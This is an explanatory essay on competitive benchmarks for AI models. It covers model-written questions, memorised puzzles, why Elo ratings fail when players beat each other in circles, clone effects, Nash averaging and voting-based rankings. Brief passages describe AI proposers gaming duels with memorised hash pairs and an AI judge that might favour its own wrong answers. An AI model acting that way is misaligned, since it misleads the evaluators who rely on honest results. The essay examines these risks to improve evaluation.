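A model that writes its own questions can draw on problems from its training data, so its questions may look more original than they are. Guo and colleagues credit one question by Gemini 2.5 Pro with "a high degree of novelty". It concerns an infinite series with the terms 1/n^s, where n runs through the whole numbers. A term is positive if the sum of the digits of n in base 3 is even, and negative if it is odd. The task is to extend the series to s = 0 and find its value there.

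However, the place values in base 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, which are all odd. The digit sum is therefore odd exactly when n itself is odd, and the signs simply alternate:

−1/1^s + 1/2^s − 1/3^s + 1/4^s − …

This is a textbook series, the Dirichlet eta function with its sign reversed, and its value at s = 0 is −1/2. The reference answer leaves the result as a complicated infinite sum with the same value. A model that recognised the series could have given −1/2 from memory, and the graders would then have had to notice that the two answers were equal.

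At least three people checked each question in the league and found none that were unsolvable or inconsistent. To detect copying, the researchers compared the wording and general meaning of the questions with thousands of benchmark problems, and found little similarity. For long-running leagues, they propose storing past questions and rejecting new ones that are too similar. Zhao and colleagues searched the web for 100 of their questions and found exact matches for 2%. Such checks catch copied or lightly reworded questions, but they would probably miss a familiar problem in a disguise like this one.

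Recognising a problem can also mislead a model. DeepSeek-R1 got the base-3 question wrong by using a method that works for a different kind of series. Guo and colleagues counted 22 such mistakes among 280 mathematics answers.

Henniger and Poesia rely on competition to discourage recycled puzzles, since the opponent may have memorised them too. GPT-5.5 once disguised the data of the first Bitcoin block as a puzzle with a missing number. Finding the number by trial and error could have taken up to four billion attempts, but Claude Opus 4.7 remembered it and the round was a draw.

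This defence fails if only the proposer knows the answer. Many of the hardest puzzles use cryptographic hash functions, which turn an input into a string of characters that is practically impossible to convert back. A proposer that remembers a published input and its hash can set a puzzle that an opponent can solve only by remembering the same pair. GPT-5.5 based one puzzle on a published test value, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 happened to recognise it. A laboratory could also train its model on private pairs that no opponent would know.

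Hashing appears in 48% of GPT-5.4's puzzles, though most of these don't necessarily depend on memorised values. When GPT-5.4 was later given its own valid puzzles without its notes, it failed to solve 17% of them. It had probably built many of those by working backwards from the answer, which takes less skill than solving them.

Other models also used some topics more than others. Gemini 3 Flash used bit manipulation, operations on the binary digits of numbers, in 81% of its puzzles, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote puzzles about lambda calculus, a formal system for describing computation. A proposer could rise in the ranking because its opponents happen to be weak at the topic it uses most. To check this, Henniger and Poesia gave all the valid puzzles to three models that had not taken part in the duels. How often a proposer's valid puzzles defeated these three models correlated at 0.99 with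 how often they had defeated opponents in the duels. Models were also no better at solving puzzles by a model from their own company. The difficulty of a model's puzzles therefore does not seem to depend on particular opponents, but it could still depend on a few topics that nearly all current models find hard.

### The limits of the proposers

When models write the questions, a tournament has no fixed maximum difficulty, but the questions can only be as hard as the models can make them. In the Token Games, GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of the valid puzzles it faced. If two models could each solve every puzzle the other wrote, and made no mistakes in their own puzzles, they would draw every round.

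In MathDuels, 19 models each write 30 mathematics problems and try to solve everyone else's. Xu, Jin and colleagues treat each attempt as a match between a solver and a problem, so that the Bradley-Terry model applies:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

Here, s is the solver's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems, and its final rating is the average of its author and solver ratings. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because the other models solved only 63% of its problems. Every solver succeeded on the same 39% of the problems, which were therefore too easy to be useful.

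To make the problems harder, each author writes instructions for itself, then writes a problem, then revises it to require deeper reasoning. With the four strongest authors, solvers got 5% of answers wrong when the authors wrote problems in a single step and 25% when they used the full procedure. So the difficulty of the test depends heavily on the harness as well as on the models.

It also rises when better models join. At least one of the three best older solvers failed on about 28% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8% of the problems written by the other models. The 28% figure is based on only about 60 problems, but it fits the designers' claim that the test gets harder as models improve. Proposers in the Token Games also make their puzzles harder during a duel. Opponents solved 594 of the 918 puzzles from the first round and 490 from the last.

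Harder problems are also harder to check. In the Token Games, the proposer must supply a working solution, so a model cannot win a round with a puzzle it has no answer to. Mathematical problems often cannot be checked automatically. When a solver in MathDuels disagrees with the model that wrote the problem, GPT-5.4 decides whether the problem has a single well-defined answer and which of the proposed answers is correct. It rejected 11 of the 570 problems. Models also get limited credit for hard problems that they wrote but answered wrongly themselves.

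However, GPT-5.4 was also a competitor and came first as a solver. If it makes the same mistake when verifying as when solving, it could mark its own wrong answer as correct. The risk is greatest for the hardest problems, where the other models are least likely to give the right answer.

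## Why one rating cannot describe players who beat each other in a circle

Even if every match in a league is fair, the ranking can mislead because the rating formula gives each model a single strength. Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of their games, B beats model C in 70% and C beats A in 70%. If every pair plays equally often, each model wins 70% of its games against one opponent and 30% against the other, so all three win half their games. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives them the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points however many games they play.

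Such a circle is the simplest case of non-transitivity. The extreme version is rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock, even though paper always wins.

### The condition on every triangle

Balduzzi and colleagues also give the exact condition under which Elo ratings do work. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An even match has log-odds of 0, a 70% chance of winning about 0.85 and a 90% chance about 2.20. In the Elo model, the log-odds of a match are simply the rating gap on another scale, with 174 points to one unit. Since rating gaps add up, log-odds must too. An Elo rating can reproduce all the win probabilities only if, for every three players,

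log(p_AB / p_BA) + log(p_BC / p_CB) + log(p_CA / p_AC) = 0

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. In the 70% circle, the sum is about 2.5.

The condition can also fail without a circle. Suppose that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%, perhaps because A has found a weakness in C's play that B has missed. These results clearly rank A first, B second and C third. But adding the log-odds of the first two matches gives 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28, which would give A a 57% chance against C, while the actual log-odds for that match are 2.20. The best-fitting ratings keep the players in the right order but predict 67%, 64% and 78% for the three matches, each wrong by 12 percentage points.

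Elo can also rank players in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a group of three in which one player narrowly beats both others. If P beats Q and R 55% of the time each, and Q beats R 90% of the time, then over one game against each opponent P averages 1.10 points and Q averages 1.35. Elo therefore rates Q about 63 points above P and predicts that Q will win 59% of their games, when Q wins 45%. A model that narrowly beats every opponent can thus be rated below one that loses to it but beats weak opponents more often.

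In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), 23 of the 50 agents in a league trained for a card game move two or more places depending on whether the ranking counts games or matches.

### Splitting a results table in two

Balduzzi and colleagues split a results table into a part that ratings can describe and a part they can't. They average each player's log-odds against the whole field, including a zero for the player against itself. The differences between these averages form the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. In the 70% circle, every average is zero, so the whole table is cyclic. In the example with 55%, 52% and 90%, the averages are 0.80 for A, −0.04 for B and −0.76 for C.

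| Match | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.64 |
| B against C | 0.08 | 0.72 | −0.64 |
| C against A | −2.20 | −1.56 | −0.64 |

The last column is a perfect circle: B has the edge over A, A over C, and C over B. The transitive part is larger in every match, so it hides the circle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, offer a statistical test for such a cyclic part and note that the cyclic part produces actual circles when it dominates the transitive part.

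Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose as a repair, keeps the cyclic part in the prediction. In its simplest form, each player has a rating r and two further numbers, x and y:

log-odds of A beating B = r_A − r_B + (x_A · y_B − y_A · x_B)

The numbers x and y give each player a position on a map. The term in brackets is positive when B is less than half a turn anticlockwise from A around the map's centre. Three players spaced evenly around the centre can therefore each have an edge over the next one anticlockwise. If their ratings are equal and each is 0.99 units from the centre, the formula gives the 70% circle.

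Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on published results for eight Go programs, three of which beat each other in a circle. One was a version of AlphaGo that used its value network, which estimates who is winning. Another was a version of AlphaGo that used its policy network, which suggests moves. The third was the older program Zen.

| Result | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
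| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. But a formula with three numbers per player should fit the results of eight programs better than a formula with one, whether or not it has captured anything real. Bertrand and colleagues ran a harder test by hiding 20% of the pairings in each results table and predicting them from the rest. Their variant of Elo, which gives each player one number for strength and another for consistency, predicted the hidden pairings better on average than both Elo and multidimensional Elo. Its advantage was largest in games with strong cyclic parts. On tables of pure noise, the extra numbers only led to overfitting.

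Multidimensional Elo predicts matches but doesn't identify the best player. Ranking the players by r alone ignores the cyclic part, and Vadori and Savani (2023) prove in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* that this ranking can still misorder players who form no circle. They instead compress the results before fitting Elo, so that a narrow advantage counts almost as much as a large one. If the players have a consistent order, enough compression always recovers it, and P comes out ahead of Q. But a league then has to know who holds each narrow advantage, which takes a lot of games.

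### The spinning top

How much this matters depends on how common circles are among a league's players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of styles at that skill level that beat one another in circles. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The middle is wide because many half-good styles each have weaknesses that some other style can exploit. Strong players have fixed most of their weaknesses, so the shape narrows again at the upper end. If this is right, a ranking is most trustworthy among the best players.

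Czarnecki and colleagues prove that enormous circles exist. In their construction, strategies use their first moves as a code to identify themselves. Each one then looks up its opponent in a shared table that lists who should win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one circle that links all the strategies. If each player can send n bits of information while either player can still win, the set can contain 2^n strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits, enough for a circle of 2^1000.

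No sensible player would lose on purpose like this, so the proof shows only that many circles are possible at middling skill. The evidence for the narrowing towards the top comes from experiments with about 1,000 programs per game. Most were search programs that looked ahead to different depths, with random variations, and some were designed to lose. The researchers measured the width by finding the mixture of players that nobody could beat on average, setting that group aside, and repeating the search among the rest. A bigger group means more circularity. In games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, the biggest groups were at middling skill.

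Blotto, a game from economics textbooks in which players secretly divide troops between battlefields, did not fit the pattern, because its groups kept growing as skill rose. Any fixed division of troops loses to some other division, so good players have to be unpredictable.

Language models could depart from the picture in several ways. Most basically, the best models in a league may be far from the best possible play. For example, strong models lost every game of Connect Four to a search program. If a league's leaders play the game at only a middling level, they are in the widest part of the picture.

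The programs in the experiments were also unusually alike, since most differed mainly in how far they searched. Language models differ in their training data and methods, and the same model can play well in a familiar chess position and make illegal moves in a strange one. Some of the games in current leagues may not have the spinning-top structure. Poker and Werewolf reward bluffing, and Bertrand and colleagues mention Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, and Blotto as games considered cyclic.

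Near-perfect play may not prevent these circles either. In Go, a superhuman program easily beats amateurs, amateurs beat an adversary built to defeat that program, and the adversary can beat the program.

### Chess and xiangqi

The largest study of circles among human players supports the spinning top, with some reservations about its method. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) collected over a billion games from Lichess and an older chess server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They sorted the players into bands by rating and treated each band as a single player. One band beat another if its average score was positive after both had played White and Black. They then counted the circles of three that ran through each band, and measured the same kind of groups as Czarnecki and colleagues. Both measures peaked between ratings of 1300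 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020 and fell on either side. The largest groups contained about 50 bands.

Each band averages over many people, which cancels out most individual styles, so a circle between bands is little evidence of how those styles interact. Any positive average counts as a win, so neighbouring bands can form circles by luck. When two bands had never met, the researchers filled the gap with the score predicted by Elo, which cannot produce circles. These gaps are most likely at the extremes of the scale, where there are few players, so part of the narrowing at the top and bottom may come from how the gaps were filled.

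Bertrand and colleagues studied individual strong players instead of grouping players by rating. They used 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main component of the results was fully transitive. In the strategy video game StarCraft II, the main component was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result is consistent with circles being rarer among the strongest players, but the researchers did not run the same analysis on weaker players.

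*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the band method to just over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform. It too found the most circles among the middle bands, which won between 40% and 60% of their matches. With so few games, Elo predictions probably filled much of the table.

Li and colleagues also report a circle among three versions of one program, saved at different points in its self-play training. Black beat red 62% of the time, red beat blue 54%, and blue beat black 63% (the text says that red beat black, evidently a slip). Each pair played at least 100 games. In about 100 games, red's 54% could easily be luck, and if blue is really the better player of the two, there is no circle. Even then, a single rating for each player doesn't fit the results. Based on the other two results, blue should beat red about 74% of the time, but it won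 only 46%, and a gap that large is unlikely to be luck.

### Language models

There is less evidence for language models. In *Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025), 20 models played five games in an environment called Qi Town. Every pair played each game three times, for 2,850 matches in all. The researchers drew an arrow from the winner of each best-of-three series to the loser, then looked for loops, in which the arrows lead from one model through others and back to the first.

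| Game | Loops | Models in the longest loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 93 | 17 |
| Reversi | 79 | 17 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 79 | 19 |
| Free-Style (the models agree on the rules first) | 93 | 19 |
| Chess | 8 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues take the loops as a sign that models have distinct strengths against different opponents. Luck alone would also produce many loops. If all 20 models were equally good and each match were a coin flip, an average of 285 of the 1,140 possible trios, or a quarter, would form a circle, and there would almost always be a loop through all 20 models.

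The models differed in skill, at least in Gomoku, where DeepSeek V3 averaged 17 wins in 19 games and o4-mini averaged one. But in a round robin without draws, the win totals determine the number of three-player circles, because every trio that isn't a circle contains one model that beat the other two, and a model with w wins beat w(w − 1)/2 such pairs. A single round with the average Gomoku totals would contain 105 circles. A round with the same totals would contain exactly as many even if each model had one fixed strength and the circles came from luck. Only repeated matches between the same models can separate luck from style, and three matches are far too few to do so.

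The low figure for chess is also weak evidence that chess is more orderly. Most of the games were drawn, with Gemini 2.0 Flash drawing 17 out of 19 on average, and a pair of models with no winner adds no arrow that could form part of a circle.

Circles caused by luck also occur mostly where many players have similar strengths. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) contains a proof that, when players' strengths are evenly spaced, these circles arise almost entirely between close neighbours, who are the hardest to tell apart. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives a cautious bound of 356 games per pairing to detect a gap of 50 Elo points, which is a 57% win rate. Its experiments used 10 to 18 games per pairing and pooled them to compare the models. Game Arena's full quotas for chess and poker are also below the bound.

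The best measurement so far, from the game Werewolf, found no circles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared eight models over 31,472 games and checked which model in each pair beat the other more often. The results put the models in order from first to last, whereas deciding each pair by coin flip would have produced an average of 14 circles of three. Resampling the games 1,000 times produced an average of 0.047 circles per sample, so luck is unlikely to have hidden many. Elo and two other ranking methods, including one that counts how many opponents each model beats, gave the same order.

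This is good evidence that the Elo order was right for those eight models. It doesn't show that their log-odds add up around every triangle, since they can fail to add up even when no models beat each other in a circle. Werewolf is also a team game with eight seats, so the result between two models depends partly on the six other players, which may obscure any advantage a model has against a particular opponent.

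No comparable count seems to have been published for chess, poker or the other games in Game Arena. In their November 2026 tables, Plomecka and colleagues give each model a rating and a margin of error for each game, but neither can reveal a circle. In a 70% circle with a million games, the margin would be tiny, yet every prediction would still be wrong by 20 percentage points. The match records would be enough to check each group of three models for a circle, provided each pair had played enough games.

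The overall ranking could contain circles even if none of the ten games did. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C in chess; B, C, A in checkers; and C, A, B in poker. Then A beats B in two of the three games, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Game Arena's models do differ this much between games, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results in chess and Dots and Boxes show.

Circles are easier to find when language models judge answers instead of playing. *Close and Sort* (2026) used groups of models matched for ability and found at least one circle in 1,249 of 3,600 sets of judgments. The judges may have caused many of these circles, and matching the models by ability also makes circles more likely.

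The closest recent figures from a game come from the card-game league in *Alpha-Kitten*, whose players are not language models. About 15% of the trios among its top 20 agents form a circle, compared with the 25% expected if coin flips decided each matchup. The researchers also had these 20 agents play two language models, 200 games against each. The best agent won 92.8% of its games and the worst 82.5%, a difference too large to be luck. But an agent's rank in the league did not predict how well it did against the language models (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.12).

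## How ratings change with the field of opponents

In the 70% circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three players average 50% and get the same rating. Suppose two clones of B enter the league, and all five players meet equally often. A beats three of its opponents 70% of the time and the fourth 30% of the time, so it averages 60%. Each B plays A, C and two copies of itself and still averages 50%, while C drops to 40%.

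A now leads the league, although every model plays as it did before. A Bradley-Terry fit puts A about 57 Elo points above each B and 113 above C, and predicts that A will win 66% of its games against C. A actually wins 30%, so the error for this pairing has grown from 20 percentage points to 36. As more copies of B are added, the prediction approaches 84%. Cloning C instead would put B first, and cloning A would put C first.

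Adding copies of a player raises the ratings of players who beat it and lowers the ratings of those who lose to it. The copies would change nothing if, for any three players, the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C added up to the log-odds of A beating C, because the ratings would then predict every match correctly. When they don't add up, copies can distort the ratings even if no three players beat each other in a circle. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) return to the example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each player, Elo predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time. They calculate that with ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%.

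A weak entrant can also change which of two stronger players ranks first. In the example where P beats both Q and R 55% of the time but Q beats R 90% of the time, Elo rates Q above P. If R leaves the league, Elo rates P above Q.

Exact clones are probably rare among language models, but closely related models are common. Of Game Arena's 39 models in November 2026, 14 came from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, eight from Google and five from xAI. If each company's models share a weakness, a rival that can exploit the one in OpenAI's models gains more than a rival that can exploit the one in xAI's, because it faces more of them. This imbalance can arise by accident, but a company could also enter many variants on purpose.

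Researchers who train game-playing programs have run into the same problem. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa et al., 2026) mentions preliminary experiments in which the Elo ratings of unchanged programs "could vary significantly" when the set of programs changed, but gives no figures. For its main results, the paper instead reports each program's win rate against one fixed opponent. This keeps the field constant, but the results then depend on which opponent was chosen.

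Their Othello results show how much that choice can matter. Two versions of AlphaZero each scored 97% in 100 games against a player that moves at random, which would make them equals. Against the researchers' usual baseline program, one scored 58% and the other 17%, a gap of about 330 Elo points. When the two versions played each other, the stronger one won 87% of the games, which implies about the same gap. The tie against the random player may be partly luck, since each version lost only about three games, but an opponent that weak can hardly separate strong players anyway.

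### Tit-for-tat and its opponents

A famous tournament result from around 1980 also depended on the field of opponents. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move, scored the most points in both tournaments. Many readers concluded that it was a good strategy in general.

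Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argue in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that tit-for-tat's first place depended on Axelrod's entrants and format. Simple arithmetic shows how the entrants can matter. Suppose each of five players plays every other player once, for 200 moves. In one field, three play tit-for-tat, one always cooperates and one always defects. In the other, one plays tit-for-tat, three always cooperate and one always defects.

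| Strategy | Points with three tit-for-tats | Points with three unconditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1,999 | 1,999 |
| Always cooperate | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Always defect | 1,612 | 3,204 |

Tit-for-tat scores the same in both fields, but it wins only the first, because the defector can exploit one opponent there and three in the second.

A similar reversal occurred in Axelrod's tournaments. He reported that a more forgiving program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anybody had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, which had a larger and different field, and it came 24th.

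The format mattered because Axelrod ranked programs by total points. Tit-for-tat never defects until its opponent has, so it can't outscore its opponent in a match. If a league recorded only wins, draws and losses, as Game Arena does, tit-for-tat could never do better than a draw. The unconditional defector would win all four of its matches in both fields.

### Close and lopsided matches

Even with the same entrants, a model's rating can depend on how often it meets each of them. Game Arena's scheduling program ends lopsided pairings early, and Plomecka and colleagues found in a simulation that this can affect ratings. They removed each of the 39 models in turn and entered it again as a newcomer, drawing its new match results from its existing rating in each game so that its simulated skill did not change. The top three models still came back with overall ratings 61 to 71 points lower, while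 GPT-5.6 Luna, near the bottom, came back 22 points higher.

The difference came from the number of matches in each pairing, not from luck. When the researchers replaced the random results with their expected values, no model's final rating moved by more than 2.5 points. In 98% of the pairings where the models were at least 400 points apart in a game, the simulated scheduler always stopped after two matches, whereas the real one had played an average of 6.9.

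Suppose model X is 400 Elo points ahead of model Y in checkers, where it takes 91% of the match points, and level with Y in poker. If they play ten matches of each, X takes 70% of the match points overall, a gap of about 150 Elo points. If they play two matches of checkers and ten of poker, X takes 57%, a gap of about 48. Game Arena gives each of its ten games equal total weight in the overall ranking, but the game with more matches can still dominate within a single pairing.

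The effect arises because a single overall rating summarizes ten different strengths. Two models playing the same game differ by an average of 235 points in that game's ratings, but by only 92 in the overall ratings. The simulation had no circles within any game, so circles in real tournaments could add to the problem.

If the other ratings stayed the same, Gemini 4 Carbon would get a rating between 353 and 363, about level with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. In the published ranking, it leads them by more than 60 points. Carbon's published margin of error is only about eight points either way, because the resampling used to calculate it keeps the number of matches in each pairing fixed.

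The order of the models is more stable than the distances between them. Plomecka and colleagues recalculated the ranking, giving every pairing equal weight. This reversed the order of 22 of the 741 pairs of models, but no model moved more than four places and the same four stayed at the top.

### Equal ratings, different strengths

In an earlier Game Arena ranking of 23 models, Claude Opus 5 had an overall rating of 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243, which predicts a nearly even contest. By November 2026 their ratings were 248 and 222. Plomecka and colleagues list all 378 matches between them.

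| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Opus won 170 matches and Sol 169, with 39 draws. This near tie depends on the schedule, because results differed greatly between games and more than half of the matches were poker. If each of the nine games counted equally, Opus would take about 59% of the points. If only chess, poker and bargaining counted, Sol would take about 74%. The choice of games can therefore affect a ranking, much as the choice of opponents does.

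Differences in how much the models reasoned may explain part of the pattern. Opus wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the first four games in the table, and Sol wrote about twice as much as Opus in poker and bargaining. But Opus also wrote three times as much as Sol in Coin Game, where they tied, and slightly more in chess, where Opus lost every match.

### Nash averaging

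Since clones distort a plain average, one repair is to average over a different mixture of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which uses a mixture of players that no other mixture can beat on average, measured in log-odds. If two coaches each sent out a player drawn at random from such a mixture, for example half A and half B, neither could gain by changing their mixture alone, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Each player's score is its average log-odds against that mixture.

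In the 70% circle, the mixture is one-third A, one-third B and one-third C, and all three players score 0. When two clones of B enter, the three Bs split B's third and get one-ninth each. A's gains against the Bs still cancel its losses against C, so every score remains 0.

The calculation is fast even for a large league, but it needs a win rate for every pair. Game Arena has no results for 293 combinations of two models and a game, because the organisers retired six models before they could play those matches. Perfect records are also a problem. Opus's 4–0 record in checkers has infinite log-odds, so a league would have to adjust such results or keep playing lopsided pairings until the weaker model won a game.

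The scores can also jump after a tiny change in the results. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C beats A slightly more often than it loses, the three players form a circle and all score 0. If A instead wins slightly more often, it has the advantage over both opponents and becomes the whole mixture. B's score then falls from 0 to about −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% chance of winning. A few lucky games between A and C could therefore move B from a tie for first place to last place by a wide margin.

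Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging ignores most of the data. It can also rank models on a set of tasks by treating the tasks as opponents, and it then gives most weight to the tasks that are hardest for the best models. They applied it to AgentBench, which tests 25 language models on eight tasks. It put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and the rest on household tasks. The other six tasks got no weight, and GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

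The method does not protect against every change of field, either. When Lanctot and colleagues used it to rank eight programs on 54 Atari video games, it based the ranking on only four of the games, and four programs tied for first. They then added the scores of human players and of a player that acts at random. Neither newcomer was a clone, so the guarantee did not apply. The method again used four games, but only Breakout was in both sets, and the humans replaced one of the four leaders.

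Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, calling Nash "a harsh master". They point out that using Nash takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer a different mixture.

### Counting results as votes

Clones also cause problems in elections, where two similar candidates can split the vote and let a third win. Lanctot and colleagues therefore borrow from social choice theory, the study of voting rules. They treat each match, or each game in a set of games, as a voter that ranks the players who took part. Three of the nine voting rules they compare resist clones: ranked pairs, the Schulze method and maximal lotteries.

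Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which work like Nash averaging but use vote margins instead of log-odds. If 70 matches favour A over B and 30 favour B, the margin is 40. The rule selects a mixture of players that no other mixture beats in votes. To get a complete ranking, they place the players in that mixture in the top group, remove them, and repeat the calculation with the rest.

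With 100 matches per pair, every margin in the 70% circle is 40, and the top group contains A, B and C with one-third of the mixture each. After the cloning, the group contains A, C and all three Bs, which together keep B's one-third share. Lanctot and colleagues also rank players within a group by their shares of the mixture. That step would bring the clone problem back, because each B would have only one-ninth and rank below A and C.

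The extra computing is negligible for a league of 39 models. The main drawback is that a rule that counts each game as one vote loses information, because it treats a narrow lead in a game the same as a large one. Lanctot and colleagues concede this but also see an advantage, since the rule doesn't require comparing points in one game with points in another.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a vote. Opus leads Sol by 170 to 169 if each match between them is a vote, but by five to three with one tie if each game is. Vote margins also grow with the number of matches, so a schedule like Game Arena's would affect them unless the organisers first converted each pair's results into percentages.

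There is some evidence that voting rules can predict results better than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, from a website for human players. They used about 28,000 of the games to rank the players and checked how well each ranking predicted the order of finish in the other 3,000, repeating this with 50 random splits. Copeland's rule, which counts how many opponents each player beats overall, made the fewest errors of the methods tested, including Elo. But Copeland's rule does not resist clones, and this test did not include any of the three rules that do. With 52,958 players, the margin table for maximal lotteries would have had about 2.8 billion entries.

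### Equilibrium ratings for language models

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to rankings like Chatbot Arena's, where the field includes users' prompts as well as the models. Many similar prompts can distort a ranking just as clones do, by rewarding the same skill repeatedly. The researchers simulated developers who keep releasing whichever new model would get the highest rating. The models became increasingly specialised in the skills most common in the prompts under Elo, but remained more varied under the researchers' own ratings. The simulation assumes that developers care only about the rating, and real developers may respond less to that incentive.

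Their method is a game with three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model to answer it. The king gains when its model's answer is better, and the rebel gains when the king loses. The prompt player gains when the two answers differ clearly in quality. The rebel also receives a penalty for choosing the same model as the king, which encourages it to find a challenger. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choices. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by always choosing that model instead, so the best possible rating at equilibrium is 0.

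Such a game can have several equilibria, and the usual way of choosing between them lets clones affect the result again. It starts from the most evenly spread mixture and moves step by step to an equilibrium. With one A and three Bs, the even mixture gives 75% of the weight to B's way of playing. Liu and colleagues replace the standard measure of evenness, entropy, with affinity entropy, which compares the results of each pair of choices and counts choices with identical results as one. The starting mixture then gives A half of the weight, and the three Bs share the other half.

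In the 70% circle with a single prompt, the Nash version of this method gives all three models a rating of 0. The rebel must play A, B and C a third of the time each, since any other mixture would give the king a clear favourite that the rebel could then attack. If two clones of B are added, the rebel divides B's third among the three copies, and all five models are still rated 0.

This method requires the most computation of the three. Nash equilibria are hard to compute in games with three or more players, so Liu and colleagues also offer a version based on coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser concept in which the players' choices can be coordinated. The method also involves comparing every pair of models on every prompt, which takes 544,000 judgments for 17 models and 500 prompts at eight judgments per comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro made these judgments, and the researchers warn that it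 may have favoured its own answers.

The rules of the three-player game are also a choice. For example, rewarding the prompt player for separating the models gives weight to prompts on which the leading models differ, which may not be the prompts that matter most to users. Clones of existing models should no longer affect the ratings much, but a new model that plays differently can still change the equilibrium, and with it every model's rating.

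### When the field is the right one

Clones sometimes carry information, but all three repairs assume they don't. Suppose a company wants an AI model to negotiate for it and expects three-quarters of its opponents to play like B and a quarter like C. Against those opponents, A would win 60% of the time, B 55% and C 35%. The company should choose A. A plain average over a field with the same proportions would rank A first, but Nash averaging would rate all three equally. Lanctot and colleagues make the same point about tasks, noting that if a method ignores copies of a task, nobody can use copies to give an important task more weight.

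A rating should therefore depend on the field when the field resembles the opponents a model will meet in use. Axelrod's result would be good advice for someone whose partners behave like his entrants. But current leagues don't choose their fields to match the opponents a model will meet. Game Arena's field depends on which models four companies release and how long the organisers keep them in the schedule. As a result, 14 of 39 negotiations are against OpenAI's models, a share that customers shouldn't expect in their own use.

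A league could publish a win rate for every pair of models in each game, along with the number of matches behind it, so that users could weight the opponents and games to match their own situation, as the company in the example did. They would still need enough matches in each pairing, including the lopsided ones, and no weighting would help with an opponent that plays unlike any model in the league.

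## How self-play training overfits to particular opponents

A player's training opponents affect what it learns, much as the players in a league affect its ratings. A player that practises only against its own latest version can keep getting better at beating that version without getting better at the game.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose version 1 of a player always plays rock. Version 2 trains against version 1 until it learns the best response (the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent), which is to always play paper. If a draw counts as half a win, version 2's score rises from 50% when it always plays rock, to 75% when it plays rock and paper equally often, to 100% when it always plays paper. This looks like steady progress. Version 3 then learns to play scissors, and version 4 learns to play rock again. But against a field with equal numbers of rock,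 paper and scissors players, every version scores 50%.

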